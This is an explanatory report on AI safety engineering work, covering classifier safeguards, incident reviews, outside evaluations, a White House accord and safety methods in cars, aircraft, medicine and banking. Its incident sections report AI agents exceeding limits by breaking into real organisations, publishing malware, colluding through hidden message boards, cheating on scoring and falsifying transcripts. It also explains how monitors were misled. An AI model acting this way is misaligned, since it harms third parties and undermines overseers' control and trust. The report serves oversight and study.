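The clearest result is the lower cost. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%. Some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software rather than from the layered design.

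The new architecture probably explains little of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% of requests when they set its threshold for the new comparison. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.05% would still mean 5,000 refusals, and nearly all of them would be mistakes if harm were as rare as in the earlier example.

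The security results rest on few discoveries. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and no method that worked on all eight questions. If the final system were as weak as the older design, they would still find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. There is better evidence that reading requests and replies together helped, because attackers found eight serious weaknesses in the three newer designs in about 993,000 attempts, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the older design's rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the questions and rewards changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme also found methods that defeated the design with the low-compute classifier, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

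OpenAI also uses layers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. Only conversations that do are examined by a second classifier, which needs more computing power.

### Release and monitoring

Tests cannot reproduce everything that users will do, so engineers introduce a new filter in stages. They may begin with a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real conversations but does not block any. Anthropic ran its newest classifiers this way throughout December 2025, which is how it measured the 0.05% refusal rate. Engineers can then switch the filter on for a small share of traffic and increase that share if the results are good.

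Releasing a new model puts more pressure on these decisions. Anthropic's job listing *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* describes a coordinator who prepares the filters for launch, monitors them on launch day and leads the decision on whether to go ahead. The plan must include a way to return to the previous version. After launch, the coordinator tracks which customers' requests the filters flag, asks researchers to retrain classifiers that make too many mistakes, and manages exemptions for business customers.

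A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss harm spread over many. Someone preparing a cyberattack could divide the work into small tasks that each look innocent, so engineers build monitors that combine evidence from different conversations and accounts. They also defend agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. At Anthropic, a small research team tests new ways to detect misuse. According to the team's job advertisement, its engineers decide when to hand a method to a production team and when to abandon it.

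Some monitoring systems can act against an account automatically, while others pass the case to an analyst. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* lists work on both kinds of system, as well as reporting patterns of abuse to researchers, who can train the next model to resist them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic shared intelligence about some of them with authorities and other companies.

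Monitoring can conflict with privacy because investigators want records and some business customers do not want an AI company to keep any. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to satisfy both by automatically monitoring for misuse without retaining customers' data.

### On-call duty

Safeguards run day and night, so somebody has to be available when they fail. Failures can be hard to notice. Users complain when a filter wrongly blocks thousands of them, but when it stops working, they get their answers and have no reason to complain. Engineers therefore need alarms on the safeguards, such as a warning when the number of flags suddenly drops.

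Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards (Infrastructure & Evals)* says that incidents "happen regularly". The manager agrees reliability targets with other teams and keeps runbooks, step-by-step instructions for known kinds of failure. It must also be clear in advance who will respond if, for example, the system starts banning innocent users. After an incident, the team writes a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and what to change, and the manager checks that somebody makes the changes.

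Other emergencies involve a user instead of a broken system. Anthropic's *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement* covers weekend shifts and handles sensitive investigations and referrals to the police or NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. The manager works with lawyers, policy staff and engineers, and looks for repetitive work that software could take over.

### Reviewing a serious incident

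In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR also investigated the attack. Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began.

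In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. It was also given no limits on where it could search. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that would normally block a cyberattack, as is usual in tests of what a model can do. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

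The first search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it published a longer assessment, concluding that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. Reviewers had read the models' reasoning, questioned them about their actions, examined their internal activity, and rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. They found that the models' reasoning about whether the targets were real was biased,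 and that the models were recklessly willing to do harm to finish the task.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Reviewers later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from that incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. When reviewers altered the record to make the systems look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on about as often as before. Explicitly telling it that it was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

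Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. It acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

These experiments are limited because the models' answers depended on how reviewers phrased the questions, and other language models scored much of the evidence. Anthropic still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience with this kind of evidence, even though such statements misled the company in July.

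The reviewers also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents they studied in depth. The filters on released models would have blocked all three, but they flag too much to be usable in cybersecurity tests. A classifier that checks an agent's actions before they take effect would have stopped two. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the model's written reasoning and about 50% without it. But hiding the reasoning would not solve the problem, because the same monitor caught another model only through what that model wrote about the harm it had done. Using two monitors, one given the reasoning and one not, would cover both cases.

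Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task was impossible within the rules. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

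In simulations of similar tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Because Anthropic was investigating its own models and decisions, it has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent review.

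## What do safety engineers do at evaluators, government institutes and auditors?

Evaluators, government institutes and audit firms employ engineers to examine models and safeguards that other people built. Much like a testing team inside an AI company, these engineers write tasks, run a model on them and review what it did. But they see only what the developer agrees to show them, and they report to the public, a government or a client's board as well as to the team that trained the model.

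METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. It also reviews the risk reports that companies write about their own models and collects cases of misbehaviour. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tests some models before release and publishes many of its findings. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up similar institutes in 2024. The US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Private firms also do this work. Irregular, which built the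 faulty test environments in which Claude attacked real organisations, publishes its own assessments of new models.

### How an outside evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with an access agreement between the evaluator and the model's developer. They agree on which version of the model the evaluator will get and for how long, whether its safeguards will be on, whether the evaluator can read the model's reasoning or only its answers, and what the evaluator may publish. Evaluators test with safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and with them on to measure what a member of the public could get it to do.

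The engineers then design tasks, preferably ones whose results a program can check, such as retrieving a hidden piece of information. The UK's AI Security Institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. According to the institute, experts link the weaknesses in a range so that each successful step makes the next one possible. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so engineers can measure how far a model gets even if it doesn't complete them all.

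The difficulty labels that people assign in advance are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which the model solved 63% of the "easy" challenges, 30% of the "medium" ones, 39% of the "hard" ones and none of the "elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

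Evaluators can get a firmer scale by paying skilled people to do the same tasks and timing them. This is the basis of METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Engineers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon does not describe how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes. It also depends on the people in the comparison, since an expert who knows the software will finish sooner than one who does not.

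The UK institute applies the same idea to cybersecurity, but with a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection as well.

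To run the test, engineers connect the model to tools, limit how much text it may process, and repeat each task. A tight limit can make a capable model look weak. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is probably more informative. To avoid needless repeats, engineers can use a tool from the AI Security Institute that keeps running only the tasks whose results are still uncertain.

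Next the engineers decide whether the score reflects the model's real ability. A model may score low because it could not do the task, but also because a tool broke, it refused, or it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Engineers look for these problems in the transcripts, repair the set-up, and try again with better instructions or a larger budget. A high score can also be misleading if the model cheated. METR (2025) searched models' written reasoning for cheating in its own evaluations and concluded that the models knew users would not want them to cheat.

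Finally, the evaluator writes a report. The developer usually reads a draft and may ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets or dangerous details. The report needs to state the test conditions, because they determine what a reader can conclude.

Engineers at the UK's AI Security Institute usually plant a route through each cyber range they build. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes their latest range, Zero Energy, as a company network designed to be secure, with no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed on all 12 attempts only about 5% of the time, so the true rate on this network is probably above 78%.

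But OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, the network had no security staff to notice an intruder, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test is strong evidence that the model can get through an undefended network on its own, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform against a company with a security team, or about the publicly available version. The UK's cybersecurity agency still thought the result serious enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

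Evaluators also test what models tend to do. In September 2026 the UK institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that other people would install, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Outside testers, too, have problems containing agents. The institute has reported that agents did things it had not allowed during a routine cyber test, and in October it described how it was making its test environments more secure.

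### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of them broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI to examine the Hugging Face incident.

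METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
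- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the exercise itself encourage the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

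| Evidence | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | A small share sent through other channels |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | The research model that made up about 95% |
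| OpenAI's staff and systems | Long conversations with nine researchers, and further data on request | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, a method likely to over-represent the agents most involved in it. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

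Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that the agent had plainly been deceptive. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, so METR could not rule out that it lied in its analysis, although the investigators noticed no case of this.

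They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The exercise contributed to the problem because, by its designers' own estimate, 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The agents also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. They had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsification that METR found was small and experimental, but it matters to all evaluators because transcripts are their main evidence.

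Lack of access to the model limited METR's conclusions most. OpenAI had shut the model down and closed it even to its own researchers, so METR could not rerun parts of the incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic's reviewers had done with Claude. METR could describe what the agents did and wrote, but it could not test what would have stopped them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased other passages. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it. METR stated that OpenAI had not.

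METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. US air-crash investigators do not face this problem, because they do not need an airline's permission to investigate.

### The White House accord

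Demand for outside examiners may soon grow. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

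The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor may therefore arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

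A company that misses a deadline under the accord faces no penalty. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Similar commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 were also voluntary. Some called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing.

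Supporters can argue that a voluntary accord is better than waiting for a law. Congress is deadlocked on AI legislation, and public deadlines at least let outsiders see who has kept a promise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start, and its text leaves room for later legislation. Critics doubt that promises will change much while companies are racing one another. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race will reduce the harm.

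### Who can audit, and who should pay?

The accord does not define who is qualified to audit an AI company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records. An evaluator would try to get past a filter meant to block weapons instructions, and an auditor would check whether somebody responded each time the filter's alarm went off. Few people can do both, and METR already has trouble hiring.

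The US accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. It is unclear whether such a service would find a flaw that a frontier model had learned to conceal. Even specialists with access to the training data found this difficult.

Payment is a harder problem, because an AI company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one or limit the audit to its best controls. Desai warns that customers could mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system, and that an audit firm may end up judging controls it helped to design. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another professional, argues that good auditors also lose business to cheaper ones that do less. Both writers work in the industry that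 would benefit from stricter rules, but that does not reduce the gap in the accord.

But companies have long paid the accountants who audit their finances, and investors still rely on the results. That system depends on rules that the accord lacks. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms and barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Desai proposes some similar protections for AI, including minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai also wants requirements to match the risk, so that small developers can afford them.

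An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one conflict of interest, but METR's investigation shows that it still depends on the company for access. Government testers don't need the company's money either, but they answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the US testing centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

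## How does the job differ in cars, aircraft, medicine and finance?

Outside testers of frontier AI models are still working out who may check a company's work and who should pay for it. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have had rules on this for decades. Their safety engineers work on a product with a stated use, and the rules describe the evidence the maker must collect before selling it. Similarly, banks have long checked the statistical models they use for lending and trading. Engineers in these industries generally spend more time on analysis, documents and reviews than alignment engineers do, and less on experiments with the model.

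### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

A safety engineer starts by listing hazards, the conditions in which a product could hurt someone. For an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, the engineer considers what would happen if it delivered too much, too little, nothing, or the right dose at the wrong time. The team rates each hazard and sets requirements that reduce the risk. One requirement might be that a separate sensor stops the pump when the flow exceeds the prescribed rate. Engineers then test the pump, calculate how often its parts will fail, and use the results to argue in a safety case that the pump is acceptably safe. Someone who did not design the pump checks the argument.

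Many of the calculations concern combinations of failures. Suppose a car loses its brakes only if two separate circuits both fail, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million. If there is also a one in a million chance that a single leak disables both circuits, the total risk is about 100 times higher, and making the separate failures rarer would hardly reduce it. Engineers therefore spend much of their time looking for single faults that could disable two safeguards at once.

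A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The independent checkers, who were meant to catch this kind of mistake, missed it too.

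### Rating a hazard in a car

Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard in a particular driving situation, because a fault that is harmless in one can be deadly in another. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights failing on a dark, winding country road.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three parts of the rating. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of being in the situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability, which refers to what the driver can do rather than what the car's electronics can do, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

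A lane-keeping system's motor might suddenly turn the steering wheel at motorway speed. The car could hit a barrier or another vehicle, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving makes up more than a tenth of an average car's time on the road, so the exposure is E4. If fewer than nine in ten drivers could keep control of the car, the controllability is C3. These are the highest values in each category, and they give level D, the strictest of the standard's four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs).

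If the engineers limit the motor's force so that at least nine in ten drivers can hold the car in its lane, controllability improves by one step to C2 and the hazard falls to level C. In the full grid, reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, the level depends on the sum of the three ratings when none of them is zero. A total of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. For a lower total, the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough.

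The level determines how much work follows. At level D, engineers aim to keep dangerous random hardware failures below one per 100 million hours of operation, compared with one per 10 million at level C. The final assessor at level D must also be independent of the department that developed the system, while at level C the assessor can be a member of another team.

Engineers apply the grid mechanically, but the ratings that go into it depend on judgement, so two teams could disagree about how many drivers would keep control. To make ratings more consistent, the engineering society SAE publishes a method and sample results for steering, braking and similar systems in *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023). In a driverless taxi, nobody inside can take the wheel, so engineers can't count on a driver to make a fault less dangerous.

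### Why learned components strain the method

The traditional method requires engineers to specify what each part should do. They can specify that a brake must respond within a certain number of milliseconds, but nobody can write a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled images, so an engineer cannot find a line of code that handles a child in a costume.

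Some standard tests are also of little use for neural networks. Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, because untested code may contain bugs. A neural network runs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so a few photographs can run almost all of its code without revealing much about what it will recognise.

Data create another problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), notes in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that a learned system's performance depends heavily on both its training data and the data it receives in use. In medicine, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic, the developer, had reported that the program would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the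 time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Part of the gap may come from a different definition of sepsis, but a hospital that had relied on Epic's figure would have trusted the program too much.

A learned system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to other object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The person supervising the car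 was watching a video on a phone. ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults, and this crash involved no fault in the usual sense.

Newer documents address this gap. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, correct the problems they find, and test for others they have not thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to choose and check training data and what evidence to collect about a learned component. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, requires companies to write a safety case and provides long lists of things they might overlook. Companies must also keep measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case hold on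 the road, but the standard does not set a maximum crash rate.

In one common design, a simpler component supervises a learned one. For example, a neural network plans a car's path, and a conventional program brakes if a radar detects something too close. As long as the two are independent, engineers can apply the strictest requirements to the conventional program, which they know how to analyse. But that program can react only to what its own sensors detect, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

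### Measuring a driverless taxi

Once a vehicle has driven enough miles, engineers can compare its record directly with that of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, did this for 56.7 million miles that the company's taxis had driven without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. They took the taxis' crashes from reports that US law requires, and estimated how often human drivers crashed on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

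Insurance data also show a large difference. In a separate study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. But Waymo employees helped write both studies. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the advantage over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller.

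The mileage was still too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. US drivers kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to kill only 0.7 in 56.7 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated the distance needed. If p is the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A fleet no safer than human drivers, whose rate they took as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would have to drive about 275 million miles before its chance of avoiding a fatal crash fell below 5%. The software also changes along the way, so miles driven with an old version are only partial evidence about the new one.

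Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases. An engineer working from a list of hazards would treat the first case as urgent, even if no child had been hit.

### Aircraft

An aviation safety engineer's distinctive task is to show that the effort put into each component matches the worst outcome its failure could cause. For software, engineers follow the DO-178C standard, which has five levels. Each level has a set of objectives, such as tracing every requirement to a test, and someone other than the developer must check some of them.

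| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Rating a hazard wrongly at the start weakens all the safety work that follows. MCAS, a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, and they allowed the program to rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure and the alarms that came with it when it tested how pilots would respond.

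Learned components do not fit the table easily, because many of the objectives concern written requirements. EASA therefore wants additional evidence about the data and the learning process, including whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will fly. It divides AI into four levels by the role people play. At level 0 the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The role people play also matters for software tools used on the ground, which may need no approval of their own if people fully and independently verify their output.

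These rules are still proposals. EASA published a first set in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had yet to respond to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation and reinforcement learning. The systems now on show are more modest. One of ten finalists in an EASA competition helps pilots organise information and compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

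Engineers can sometimes prove that a small neural network obeys a safety rule. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), then at Stanford, studied 45 networks for a prototype system that warns drones of collisions. The networks replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with less than three megabytes, but nobody knew whether they had preserved all of the table's correct advice. The researchers' program, Reluplex, treats a network as a set of equations and searches for any input that breaks a stated rule. One rule was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved that the networks it checked obeyed this rule. It found violations of some other rules and ran out of time on one. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, so such proofs are still far from possible for a language model with billions of parameters.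 They also require rules that engineers can write as equations, which rules out a requirement such as "do not deceive the user".

### Medical devices

In medical devices, much of the job is keeping a risk management file, which covers the device from its first design until the last unit goes out of use. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for this work, engineers record each hazard, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, choose a way to reduce the risk, and check that it works. They should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective features, and only then rely on warnings in the manual.

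A program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might miss one, so its designers could have it change only the order in which radiologists read the scans, with a radiologist still reading every scan. This greatly reduces the danger, but a patient whose stroke the program misses may now wait longer than before. The engineer also adds this smaller risk to the file and weighs it against the benefit to patients whose strokes the program finds.

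The engineer also has to work out how to improve the program after it goes on sale. A US manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety, which is awkward for software that developers could retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

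Writing such a plan takes careful statistics. Suppose it allows retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the program still detects at least 90% of strokes. With 200 stroke scans in the test, the standard error of a 90% result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 86% or 94%. To narrow the margin of error to two points either way, the company would need about 860 stroke scans. It also needs new stroke scans from time to time, because engineers who keep choosing the version that does best on the same scans will gradually fit the program to the test.

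### Banks

A bank's equivalent of the independent safety assessor is the model validator, who checks models that other people built. A typical model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. An opinion writer in American Banker recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many things could go wrong at once, and too few people independent enough to object were checking them. US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, shaped the validator's job for the next 15 years.

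The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing to get changes made. Validators examine a model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its predictions with what happened. They keep monitoring the model in case customers or markets change.

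Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default in a year, so the validator expects 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14, and 260 defaults would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. But a recession makes many borrowers default together, so the validator has to decide whether the model is faulty or the year was unusual. The answer affects how much the bank can safely lend.

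Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to ask the industry about these systems.

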